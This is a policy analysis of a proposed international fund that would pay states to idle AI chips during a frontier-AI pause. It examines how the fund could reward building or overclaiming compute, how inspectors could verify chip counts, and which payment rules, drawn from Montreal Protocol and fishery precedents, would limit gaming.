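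Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, they reach this point at month 10.9. If neither country added compute, the catch-up time would start somewhat above 12 months and would not shrink.

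Gan takes the growth of compute as given and does not consider a pause fund. A fund that encouraged states to buy chips would speed up that growth, and it could do more damage if the follower bought most of them. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind in capability and no longer relying on the leader's ideas, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection.

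A fund could also make the pause last longer, because a state that broke it would lose its payments. In one version of the model, both countries also commit to the same safety research, which raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6 and lets them sustain the pause until month 25.5. A payment worth 0.1 to each country should have much the same effect if it stopped when the country broke the pause. The money would have to come from outside the two countries, though, since they would gain nothing overall by paying each other. Whether the fund made the pause more stable would then depend on how many extra chips were built because of it.

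The dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration. Doubling the inspection cost makes the agreement impossible from the start, while halving it keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. The general point that extra compute shortens the warning time, even when neither side's AI improves, depends much less on those choices.

### Plan A's case for building compute

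Some people who favour a slowdown would deliberately build more compute during it. In Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The two countries would hold back software improvements for most of that time but keep building data centres.

The project's main reason is that plentiful compute lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, a large model that reasons in readable text may need more chips than a smaller one that reasons in strings of numbers no one can interpret, but people can check the larger model's reasoning. AI systems could also use the chips for safety research. Governments can also count and guard data centres, whereas a new algorithm can leak to a secret project that can run it on few chips.

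Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the extra compute to flammable buildings that a city builds while holding back a fire. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

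How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the plan could cause one by rewarding states for building more.

Plan A tries to deal with this by placing each country's data centres within its rival's reach. American ones would go to Mongolia, where China could destroy them if the United States broke the deal, and Chinese ones would go to Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to either join the race or destroy both countries' data centres, along with the chip factories and robots that could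 replace them. By 2040, the second option could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments freeze chip production and let software improve slowly. It is not sure this would be safer, because software leaks, and cheaper methods may be harder to check. Its main argument is that governments could always add chips later, but would find it very hard to get rid of them once they were valuable. A pause fund would make that even harder, since a state that scrapped its idle chips would also lose its monthly payment.

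Plan A's reasons for building compute do not apply to a fund that pays for chips to stay off. The extra chips in Plan A are meant for safety research and for running models that people can check. An idle chip does neither, but it is just as useful as an active one to a state that breaks the pause.

Under the plan, each country would also keep a reserve of idle chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, to fall back on if the deal failed. According to Forethought, these reserves would match what each country had before the deal, with 80 per cent in the United States, 8 per cent in China and 12 per cent elsewhere. Nobody would pay for the reserves, but a state that knew the rule in advance could secure a larger one by buying chips before it signed, so even a pause without a fund could reward building.

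## How claimed compute capacity could be inflated and checked

Claiming more chips is cheaper than buying them. Suppose a province announces an AI campus for 100,000 H100-equivalents. Builders have finished or started halls for 60,000, and technicians have installed 30,000. Only 24,000 of those work, because some have failed and others still lack network cables. Customers keep an average of 8,000 busy. The last column shows what a fund would owe if it accepted each of these figures and paid $2,000 a month per H100-equivalent.

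| Grade of capacity | H100-equivalents | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100,000 | $200 million |
| Built or under construction | 60,000 | $120 million |
| Installed | 30,000 | $60 million |
| Working | 24,000 | $48 million |
| Used | 8,000 | $16 million |

An official could call any of these figures the campus's capacity. If the fund is replacing lost income, the relevant figure is 8,000, because the other chips earned nothing. But the inspectors policing the pause need to know about all 24,000 working chips, because a state that broke the agreement could switch them all on. The state would therefore report 24,000 honestly to the inspectors and have a reason to bill the fund for the same number.

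### Announced and operating data centres

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 large data centres due to open that year, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Builders had started on only 5 gigawatts. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Nearly 6 gigawatts had opened in 2025. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 projects announced that year have not reached the construction stage. Developers have their own reasons to announce more than they will build, as the speculative grid requests in Texas showed.

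SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 sites in China and found over 24 gigawatts of delivered capacity, about 20 being built or planned, and about 30 that developers had only announced. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported these figures in *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*. Adding all three categories would give about 74 gigawatts, roughly three times the delivered capacity.

Some published figures combine operating and planned capacity. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that capacity in the city of Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, grew more than tenfold, but it compares 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025 with 12.5 gigawatts "operating and planned" in June 2026. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that a campus there has entered operation with a planned total of 2 gigawatts, which leaves unclear how much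 of it was running.

Even a finished data centre with a power supply may contain no chips. World Journal cites a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report, which found that customers in China were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both Chinese and imported chips were scarce. The report also estimated that Chinese chips provide 10 to 30 per cent as much computing power per watt as imported ones. A data centre with enough electricity for 10,000 H100-equivalents of imported chips could therefore run only 1,000 to 3,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips. A fund that estimated capacity from a building's power connection, assuming imported chips, could overpay by a factor of three to ten.

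### Unused capacity in China

China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more being built or planned, according to Huxiu. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, calculated that the country's AI chips were available for about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. A fund that paid for all the available hours would pay for about 2.7 times as many as customers used.

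The answer depends on what "used" means. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, distinguishes five measures:

- how many racks contain equipment
- how much of that equipment stays on
- how hard the chips work while they are on
- how much of a training run's computing power survives breakdowns and waiting for data
- how much of the capacity brings in paying customers

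Guancha gives the example of a centre built for about 1,000 chips in a western Chinese city. Less than half of its racks were full, and the servers in them ran at less than 30 per cent of capacity, so the centre was using under 15 per cent of its planned capacity. Guancha also points out that 1,000 badly connected chips may accomplish less than 200 well-connected ones. A count of chips, or of their theoretical top speed, would not show this difference.

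Official totals are hard to reconcile with these figures. China's government put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An H100 performs slightly less than one PFLOPS (a thousand trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, so this would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. But it would take only 434,000 chips running all year to supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and most Chinese chips are weaker than an H100.

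Part of the gap may come from chips that arrived late in the year, or from centres that only one count includes. The official total might also count 8-bit operations, which many chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty guards against this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast with half the bits has the same measured capacity.

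China is an example of what can happen when governments reward capacity for its own sake. Huxiu says that local officials are judged on investment, racks and PFLOPS, while the companies that rent chips care about hours of use and running costs. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, an Australian security think tank's publication, says that local governments offered subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Some data centres in western China used only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, against a national target of more than 60 per cent.

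The incentives were only part of the cause. Many of these centres are far from their customers and have slow connections, and Chinese chips are often difficult to use with existing software. Demand is strong elsewhere. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes an executive at a Shanghai network company who told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time".

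The claim that 80 per cent of the capacity is idle is less reliable. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports one version, about newly built AI capacity, and attributes it to Chinese local publications cited by MIT Technology Review. Guancha objects that a similar figure in a J.P. Morgan report counts ordinary data centres together with AI ones.

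An underused data centre could be a harder case for a pause fund than a fraudulent one. Its unused chips are real and would pass a test, but paying to idle them would lack additionality because they would be idle anyway. Paying only for capacity that had previously been in use would exclude them, but an owner who expected that rule could run pointless calculations beforehand to raise recorded use, much as the Maine paper mill inflated its baseline.

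### Hidden chips and invented chips

Arms-control inspectors mostly look for weapons that a state has not declared. A state rarely gains by declaring missiles it does not have, because the treaty may require it to destroy them. Under a pause fund, a state could have reasons both to hide chips and to claim chips it does not have.

Without inspections, no payment can deter states from both hiding real chips and inventing fake ones. A state that hides a chip loses the payment for it, but this deters hiding only if the payment is worth more to the state than the secret chip. To deter invention, the payment must be less than the cost of a fake. The fake in the first section cost $2,000, while a payment of $2,000 a month comes to $120,000 per chip over a five-year pause. A total payment below $2,000 would hardly persuade anyone to give up a good chip.

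A state can also hide its new chips and declare dead circuit boards in their place. Suppose it owns 8,000 ageing A100s, each with 0.32 times the capacity of an H100, and 2,000 new chips, each with 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. It declares the old chips, keeps the new ones secret and adds 2,000 dead boards to the list. The declared total of 10,000 matches the number of chips it owns, but about two-thirds of its real capacity is missing. If the fund pays a flat $2,000 per chip per month, the dead boards bring in $4 million a month.

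The hidden chips are equivalent to 5,000 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those chips could complete the largest training run their draft allows, 10²⁴ operations, in just over two days.

Paying by capacity instead of by chip would help somewhat. The state would then receive $5,000 a month for each new chip, and would give up $10 million a month by hiding all 2,000. A company would probably declare them, but a government that wanted them for a secret military project might be willing to give up $120 million a year.

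Payments may work better with private owners than with governments. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. They rate such programmes as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which are hard to find by other means. They expect the programmes to be less useful for checking whether a government itself is cheating.

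A state's incentive to misreport also depends on how the treaty sets the limit. If the treaty allows every state 50,000 active chips, a state can report fewer chips than it has and keep the rest. If the treaty allows each state half of what it declares at the start, a state gains by declaring more chips than it has, even if no fund exists. The Montreal Protocol's HFC baselines create a similar incentive.

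### The checks in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their inspection rules for a treaty without a pause fund, so most of the rules address concealment. The table shows how the rules would work against both concealment and inflated claims.

| Rule | Overstated capacity | Hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Register with serial numbers | Exposes chips that two owners claim | Needs sales records to compare with |
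| Declared sites | Gives inspectors a place to count the chips | Makes a large cluster anywhere else a violation |
| Routine inspection | Effective if inspectors test the chips | Covers declared sites only |
| Challenge inspection | Rarely needed | Effective if inspectors know where to look |
| Advance notice of transfers | Hinders showing the same chips at two sites | Helps prevent declared chips from disappearing |
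| Supervised destruction | Ends claims for chips once they are destroyed | Stops a state writing off chips that still work |

Each state would have 120 days to list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and would update the list at least every 90 days. Each entry would give the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Serial numbers would expose the swap described above, which a comparison of totals would miss. The 2,000 new chips would appear in the manufacturer's records but not on the state's list, and the dead boards would have either no valid serial numbers or ones that inspectors could trace to older chips.

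The 120-day deadline may be too short for small clusters. In their plan for carrying out the agreement, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but to take two years to find the smallest. If a fund paid claims before anyone checked them, a claimant could collect $2.4 million in that time by falsely claiming 50 H100-equivalents.

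Overstatement is easier to check than concealment because the claimant can be made to produce the chip. Suppose 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips at a site are fakes. If inspectors choose 60 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only 1 per cent of the chips are fakes, inspectors need to test about 300 for the same chance of finding one. This number hardly depends on the size of the site. Some chips fail in honest data centres too, so inspectors would need a larger sample to judge whether the number of dead ones was suspicious. They can't sample hidden chips in the same way, because nobody has a list of them.

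A dead chip can look the same as a working one, so inspectors could run a calculation with a known answer and time it. Testing 60 H100s for an hour would take at most about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fiftieth of the draft's threshold for requiring approval of a training run. Larger tests could show whether the chips work together as a cluster. The inspectors would have to choose the chips and the date themselves, unlike in Baltimore, where Enerwise picked its own test day.

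Inspectors could seal a chip once they had tested it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. A seal on a rack of idle chips would help show that nobody had replaced them with dead ones between visits.

A state can request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, but the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. Each challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of those two countries. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and would normally receive at most 20 such inspections a year. Both countries would also run independent intelligence operations, which could uncover a hidden site but could not force the other country to open it.

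States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. These rules matter to a fund because one set of working chips could otherwise pass inspection at several sites. Inspecting all the sites on the same day would also prevent this.

The draft treats a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction. This makes sense in a treaty that limits compute, because a state could otherwise report a chip as broken and keep using it. But a fund that used the same register to decide payments would pay for broken chips, and owners would lose money by having them destroyed. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price. If that price were higher than the scrap price elsewhere, dealers would have a reason to import broken chips.

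### Sales records and electricity use

Checking declarations against sales records can expose both kinds of misreporting by flagging claimed chips that no manufacturer sold and sold chips that no one has declared. Scher and colleagues consider these records very useful for clusters of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents and less reliable for smaller ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking chips beyond the first sale with a worldwide registry, identity checks on buyers and later checks on location.

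Claims about chips that already exist would be harder to check. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The owners might be unable to show where they got them, so some genuine claims would look false. New chips would be easier to trace, because inspectors would follow them from the factory to a declared site.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips from customer records and the visibility of large data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If China has 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 24,000. The project calculates that a secret programme with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. However, the estimate is only about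 finding chips, and a sales record does not show whether a chip still works.

Electricity use gives a rough check on past activity. If an H100 and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, running them for a year takes about 12.3 megawatt-hours. A site that used 24,500 megawatt-hours last year could have kept at most about 2,000 H100s running all year. But once the chips are off, inspectors cannot use a meter to tell working chips from dead ones, because neither draws power.

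Power monitoring is one way to check for concealed compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it ready for finding large concentrations of computers. Power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of its false-alarm rate. Scher and colleagues list it as useful only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

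### Checks built into the chips

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware. The following ratings bear most directly on a state's claims.

| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade records | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks through software | Needs engineering but no basic research |
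| Tamper-resistant meters on the chip | Needs research and development |

To check a chip's location, a server at a known position sends it a coded message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's reply time limits how far it can be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. H100s already contain secure components that could produce the replies.

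This would give a fund a good test of whether a claimed chip exists. Someone would have to turn the chip on first, but a reply would show that it can at least run and communicate, and roughly where it is. The test would be much less useful for finding hidden chips, because an undeclared chip need not reply. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline the software update that tracking requires, and that current chips probably could not withstand tampering by a government.

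On-chip meters could record how much computing each chip had done. The H100 already has counters for this, but its makers designed them to find faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years before enough chips have them. Until then, inspectors would have to rely largely on counting and testing chips in person to establish what a state owns.

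## Fund rules that would remove the reward for building or overclaiming

Inspectors would have fewer false claims and surplus chips to find if the fund's payment rule gave states less reason to overclaim or to buy extra chips. Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and expects a 36-month pause, during which a fund will pay $1,460 a month for each idle one. The state could buy another 20,000 before the pause begins. Each would bring in $52,560 and cost $31,250, so the purchase would earn about $426 million. Housing the chips would cut the profit to about $114 million, and any value they kept after the pause would add to it.

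The table applies eight rules to this purchase. It leaves out the cost of housing the chips and their later value. It assumes that a convincing fake costs $2,000, that storing and guarding a chip costs $50 a month, and that a fund buying chips for destruction pays $25,000 for each one. A loss in the second column means only that the fund gives the state no reason to buy. The state may still want the chips for paying customers or its army.

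| Rule | Gain or loss on 20,000 extra chips | False claims | Threat to resume | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment for every idle chip | +$426 million | A fake earns $52,560 | Grows with the stock | HFC-23 credits |
| Past cut-off date | −$625 million | A fake still pays if it passes for an old chip | Old chips remain | Montreal Protocol's 1995 rule |
| Incremental cost only | −$625 million | A fake earns $1,800, less than it costs | State loses little by resuming | Montreal Protocol conversion grants |
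| Fixed sum unrelated to chips | −$625 million | Extra claims earn nothing | State loses the sum if it resumes | Montreal Protocol grants to small users |
| Half the usual rate | −$99 million | A fake earns $26,280 | State loses half as much by resuming | CDM's 2011 limit |
| Rate that falls each year, as China's subsidy did | +$295 million | A fake earns $45,990 | State loses less by resuming each year | China's HFC-23 subsidy |
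| Ban on new capacity | +$426 million before the ban starts, a violation afterwards | No effect | Stock stops growing | China's HCFC quotas |
| Payment for destruction | −$125 million | Each chip earns one payment | Destroyed chips cannot restart | Dismantled HCFC lines, scrapped trawlers |

### Paying for old chips but not for new ones

A cut-off date in the past lets a fund pay owners enough to idle their chips without rewarding new purchases, because buying another chip doesn't change what the state receives. The fund could pay the full $1,460 on the first 100,000 chips, or $5.26 billion over three years, and nothing on the other 20,000.

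The state might still buy the chips if it expected the fund to move the date. If it counted only the fund's payments, it would need to believe the chance of a move was above 59 per cent. If it could also sell each chip for $15,000 after the pause, a 31 per cent chance would be enough. The Montreal Protocol's fund gave companies some reason to hope for such a change when it reopened its 1995 rule to include factories built over the following 12 years.

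A cut-off date prevents payment for new capacity but doesn't stop companies from building it. According to IGSD (2024), China required every new HCFC-22 plant from April 2015 to have equipment for treating its HFC-23, while older plants received the subsidy. Inside Climate News (2021) found ten Chinese companies that had added HCFC-22 capacity since then or were still building it, none of it covered by the subsidy. They presumably built it because they had customers. AI companies have customers too, so a pause that paid only for old chips would still require switching off the new ones.

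The fund would also need to tie eligibility to the chip's owner. If eligibility passed to the buyer when a chip was sold, an old H100 would sell for more than an identical new one, because it would carry a claim to as much as $52,560. A state could then import old chips to collect the money. This would not add to the world's stock, but it could move more chips to states that had few before. The fund could prevent such imports by tying each claim to the chip's owner and site on the cut-off date, and cancelling the claim if the chip went abroad.

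The Montreal Protocol's fund closed its list in a similar way for imported foam chemicals. According to UNEP, a 2010 decision required countries to name the foam companies founded before 21 September 2007 and state how much each one used. A country could not later claim for amounts it had left off. The same rule in a pause fund would also penalize some hiding of chips, since a state that kept a few thousand off the list could never be paid for them.

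### Announcing a date before there is a treaty

If negotiators announce in March that chips installed after December will not qualify, buyers have nine months to install chips that will. Talks on a pause would probably last longer than that, and people would guess that a cut-off was coming.

American fishery regulators face the same problem whenever they think of limiting who may fish. As soon as a regional council starts considering limits, it publishes a control date and warns that anyone who enters the fishery after that date may not be allowed to stay. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* notice for one part of the groundfish fishery set the date at 13 September 2006, seven weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register on 1 November, so anyone who learned of it there was already too late. The council had not yet decided whether to limit access, and said it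 wanted to discourage speculation in the meantime.

These notices guarantee little. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's 2017 *Control date* notice for factory trawlers warned owners that even permits accumulated before the date might not be protected. The US fisheries agency, NMFS (2024), gave a similar warning to charter boats on the Atlantic coast and told operators to keep their fishing records, which they might later need to prove they were fishing before the date.

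Governments that might one day pay into a pause fund could do the same for AI chips. They could declare that they will never compensate anyone for chips installed after a specified past date, and advise owners to keep invoices and serial numbers. Owners would have some reason to take this seriously because these governments would control the money. The governments could make the declaration before agreeing on a pause, and if no fund were ever created, they would have lost almost nothing.

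But a later government could choose a different date. In 2009, the Montreal Protocol's fund had still not settled its 2007 cut-off date for HCFCs, according to UNEP. A declaration from several donors would be harder to abandon than one from a single government, though weaker than a treaty.

No one seems to have measured how much construction these cut-off dates prevented in fisheries or under the Montreal Protocol, so the case for them rests mainly on the arithmetic.

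### What late developers would lose

A cut-off date in the past favours states that built first. Suppose a poorer state has 5,000 chips on that date and had planned to have 50,000 by the time the pause began. At $1,460 per chip per month, it would receive at most $263 million over three years, against $2.6 billion if it had carried out its plan before the cut-off date. The state with 100,000 chips, which did more to create the danger, would receive $5.26 billion. The poorer state's government could reasonably call this unfair.

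One answer is a growth allowance, but if the fund let every state count 20 per cent more chips than it had on the date, all 20,000 extra chips in the example would qualify and the $426 million profit would return. Restricting the allowance to states with few chips would help, but a foreign cloud company could then build in one of those states and share the proceeds.

The Kigali Amendment set the cut-off date for HFC grants four years later for some late developers than for other developing countries, according to UNEP. Refrigerant factories take years to plan and tend to stay near their customers. Chips are easier to ship, so a later cut-off date for some states could draw chips to those states.

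An allowance does less harm if a state cannot enlarge it by buying chips. The fund could base it on population or national income. In 2010 the Montreal Protocol's fund did something close to this for countries that used little HCFC. It sorted them into bands by how much they used to service refrigerators and air conditioners, and offered every country in a band the same sum. A country that used between 200 and 320 tonnes, for example, could receive $560,000 up to 2020. Countries gained nothing by using more refrigerant within their band, but one just below 200 tonnes could gain $210,000 by crossing the line, a jump that a sum per inhabitant would avoid.

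The allowance could also be permission to run chips. Under the regime in *The Closing Window*, states could keep running existing AI models, and new chips would go only to monitored data centres. A late developer could then install chips for its hospitals and companies, which is presumably why it wanted them, without anyone paying it to leave them idle. Each added chip would still shorten the warning time if the state later broke the pause, so the other parties would want to cap the number.

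### Paying less than the chips could earn

Paying only incremental cost removes most of the reward for building, even without a cutoff date. If storing and guarding a chip costs $50 a month and the fund pays $50, the owner of 20,000 new chips recovers that cost but none of the $625 million spent on the chips. A fake chip would earn $1,800 in three years, slightly less than it cost to make.

It is hard to decide which costs count. Owners would want the fund to cover the loans they took out to buy their chips. Strictly, these loans are not an extra cost, because owners owe the money with or without a pause, but a pause would take away the income they would have used to repay it. If the fund repaid loans on new chips, it would be buying the chips for their owners. It could cover only loans on old chips, but it would then still need a cut-off date.

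Low payments may also fail to persuade states to join. The Multilateral Fund could pay China little for closing its HCFC industry because China had already agreed to close it. States that have not agreed to a pause have no such duty. A government that fears advanced AI might join for $50 a chip, or for nothing, but one that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would compare $50 with $1,460 and stay out.

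The fund could pay such a state more without rewarding construction. It could offer a fixed sum of $5.26 billion, set before the talks began and paid over three years. The state would then be as well off as if it had received the full rate on its 100,000 chips, and building another 20,000 would not increase the payment. But if the parties set the sum by bargaining, a state with more chips can ask for more, which gives it a reason to build before the negotiations. To prevent this, the sum would have to depend on past facts or on things like population.

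Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could gather privately owned chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, for which the Constitution requires compensation. If courts set that compensation near market value, a company could recover the price of new chips from its own government, however little the international fund paid. It is less clear whether owners would also be entitled to compensation if they were ordered to leave their chips switched off. In either case, a cut-off date in a treaty would have little effect on companies unless national law allowed governments to apply it at home.

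Making recipients pay into the fund would also weaken the incentive. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would finance the treaty's regular budget. Suppose a pause fund raised its money the same way and the state in the example contributed 40 per cent. It would then contribute 40 cents of each dollar it claimed, so its profit on the 20,000 chips would fall from $426 million to about $6 million. The largest chip owners would be paying much of their own compensation, and might reasonably ask why they needed a fund.

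### Partial and declining payments

Schneider proposed fixing the CDM by giving HFC-23 plants credits for only a share of what they burned. For the chips in the example, paying any share below 59 per cent of $1,460 a month makes buying them a loss. But the share that works depends on current rents and chip prices. At October's rate of about $2,000 a month, half would come to $36,000 over the pause, more than a chip costs. Paying half also does almost nothing to deter fakes, which remain profitable until the share falls below about 4 per cent.

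A fund that paid half would also face the commitment problem that Calel described in the CDM. States could press it to pay more later, and paying half would not make it easier for the fund to refuse.

China's subsidy for burning HFC-23 at first fell each year by an eighth of its starting rate. A pause fund that cut its rate at the same pace would still leave the state a profit of $295 million on the 20,000 chips. To remove the profit, the fund would have to halve its rate each year, and even then the state would lose only about $600 per chip. Falling payments work when the payer can require the recipient to continue without them, as China's government could with its factories. A pause fund would have no such power over a state, and its payments would be smallest when the state had kept its chips idle the longest.

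The other way to be cautious is to count fewer chips, for example by paying for the lowest number a state had in use in any of the previous three years. This works as a cut-off date if those years are already over, but states can raise the count if they are still to come. Even without gaming, a generous baseline can make a limit meaningless for years. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* points out that the cap on China's use of HFCs leaves it room to increase its emissions.

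### Banning new chips and destroying old ones

A ban on new capacity would deal with construction directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips and argues that rival states could easily verify it themselves, since they would only have to confirm that no one was producing cutting-edge chips. Scher and colleagues prefer to allow production only where inspectors can track each chip to a declared site. This would keep more of AI's benefits, but states could still legally buy more chips to idle, so the fund would need to exclude those chips from payment.

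A ban would also preserve the time available to respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, two rivals can sustain a pause as long as the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up with the leader. The catch-up time in the model never falls to that level if compute does not grow.

Neither kind of ban covers purchases made before it begins. If the parties sign in January and the ban starts in July, the six months in between are the best time to buy. The parties could freeze purchases from the day they sign, but only a backdated cut-off would deal with purchases made during the years of talks before that. Under a production ban, the owners of chip factories would also ask for compensation, as HFC producers can under the Montreal Protocol. Paying chipmakers for each chip they did not make would raise the baseline problem again.

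Destruction is the only rule in the table that removes existing chips, but it can still reward building new ones if the fund pays too much. If the fund paid $52,560 for each destroyed chip, the 20,000 extra chips would earn the same $426 million, and sooner. To prevent this, the fund has to pay less than the price of a replacement, which is difficult when chips vary. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, an A100 would fetch $8,000, so someone who could buy one for $5,000 would make $3,000. That would be less harmful than paying for the same chip to sit idle, since the chip would be gone, but it would become a real problem if manufacturers started making cheap chips to sell to the fund.

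Arms control offers good precedents for destruction. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships to be scrapped, and that most of the 97 chemical weapons plants declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention have been destroyed. Under their draft agreement, inspectors would oversee the destruction of any chip, and owners could not sell its parts without permission. This would stop someone from rebuilding a destroyed chip from salvaged parts and claiming payment for it again. Inspectors would also have to test that each chip works before it is destroyed, so that the fund does not pay for broken ones.

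The main objection to destroying chips is that they could otherwise run medical software during the pause or be used by safety researchers after it. Scher and colleagues let states keep their chips partly for this reason, and hope that strong inspection and the will to enforce the treaty will make up for the shorter warning time. Governments could later replace destroyed chips, but at full price and perhaps only after rebuilding the factories.

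The value lost by scrapping chips depends on the length of the pause. Owners normally replace chips after about four years, so scrapping them for a three-year pause would waste much of their value. Over a ten-year pause, idle chips would lose most of their value anyway, unless the pause also held back better chips. A fund could begin with chips that no one had a permitted use for. In a related proposal for HFC-23, NRDC suggested that the CDM give priority to closing HCFC-22 plants or switching them to other products, and pay the extra cost. For chips, the equivalent of switching products would be permitted work in a monitored data centre, which would earn money and so reduce the income the fund has to replace.

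### Penalties for false claims

Suppose the state does not buy the 20,000 chips but claims them anyway. Call what the claim earns *G*, the chance that inspectors discover it *q*, and the fine on top of repayment *F*. Ignoring the cost of the fakes, cheating loses money on average when

*q* × (*G* + *F*) > *G*.

If the state only has to repay what it took, *F* is zero and the condition can never hold. Repayment alone does not deter cheating, because even a state certain to be caught would only end up back where it started. Over 36 months the false claim would earn $1.05 billion. The table gives the fine needed to offset that gain.

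| Chance of discovery | Fine as a multiple of the gain | Fine in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | $9.5 billion |
| 25% | 3 | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | 1 | $1.05 billion |
| 95% | 0.05 | $55 million |

Fraud on this scale would be easy to discover. One in six of the 120,000 claimed chips would be fake, so inspectors who tested 17 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A claim for 100 fakes among 100,000 real chips is much harder to detect. Testing 60 chips would expose it only about 6 per cent of the time, so to deter it the fine would have to be 16 times the $5.3 million gain, or about $85 million. The state's honest claims bring in $146 million a month, so suspending those payments for a month would be enough.

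A fine can be hard to collect from a government. The paper mill in Maine went bankrupt before it could pay most of its penalty, and a state can refuse to pay. A fund could protect itself by holding back a quarter of each payment until the pause ended. For the state in the example, that would come to $876 million after two years. The growing reserve would also give the state more reason to continue the pause. One month before the end, a state that resumed would lose only $146 million without the reserve, but almost $1.3 billion more with it.

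The fund could also inspect every quarter and pay only after each inspection. If each inspection had an even chance of exposing the fraud, a cheat would collect one quarterly payment on average before being caught. The 20,000 fakes would then bring in about $88 million instead of $1.05 billion, and a fine of about $88 million would cancel the gain.

The Multilateral Fund's standard agreement with countries phasing out HCFCs, drafted in 2010, works along these lines. At least 60 days before the committee meets to approve an instalment, the country has to show that it has met its targets. Normally an independent organisation has to confirm this. A country that misses a target loses its right to the scheduled money until it has caught up, and the committee may deduct a set amount for every tonne over the limit. The country also gives up any claim to further funding for the same consumption,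 which ought to discourage repeat requests. That clause depends on the committee enforcing it, though, and that same year the committee agreed to pay some companies for a second conversion.

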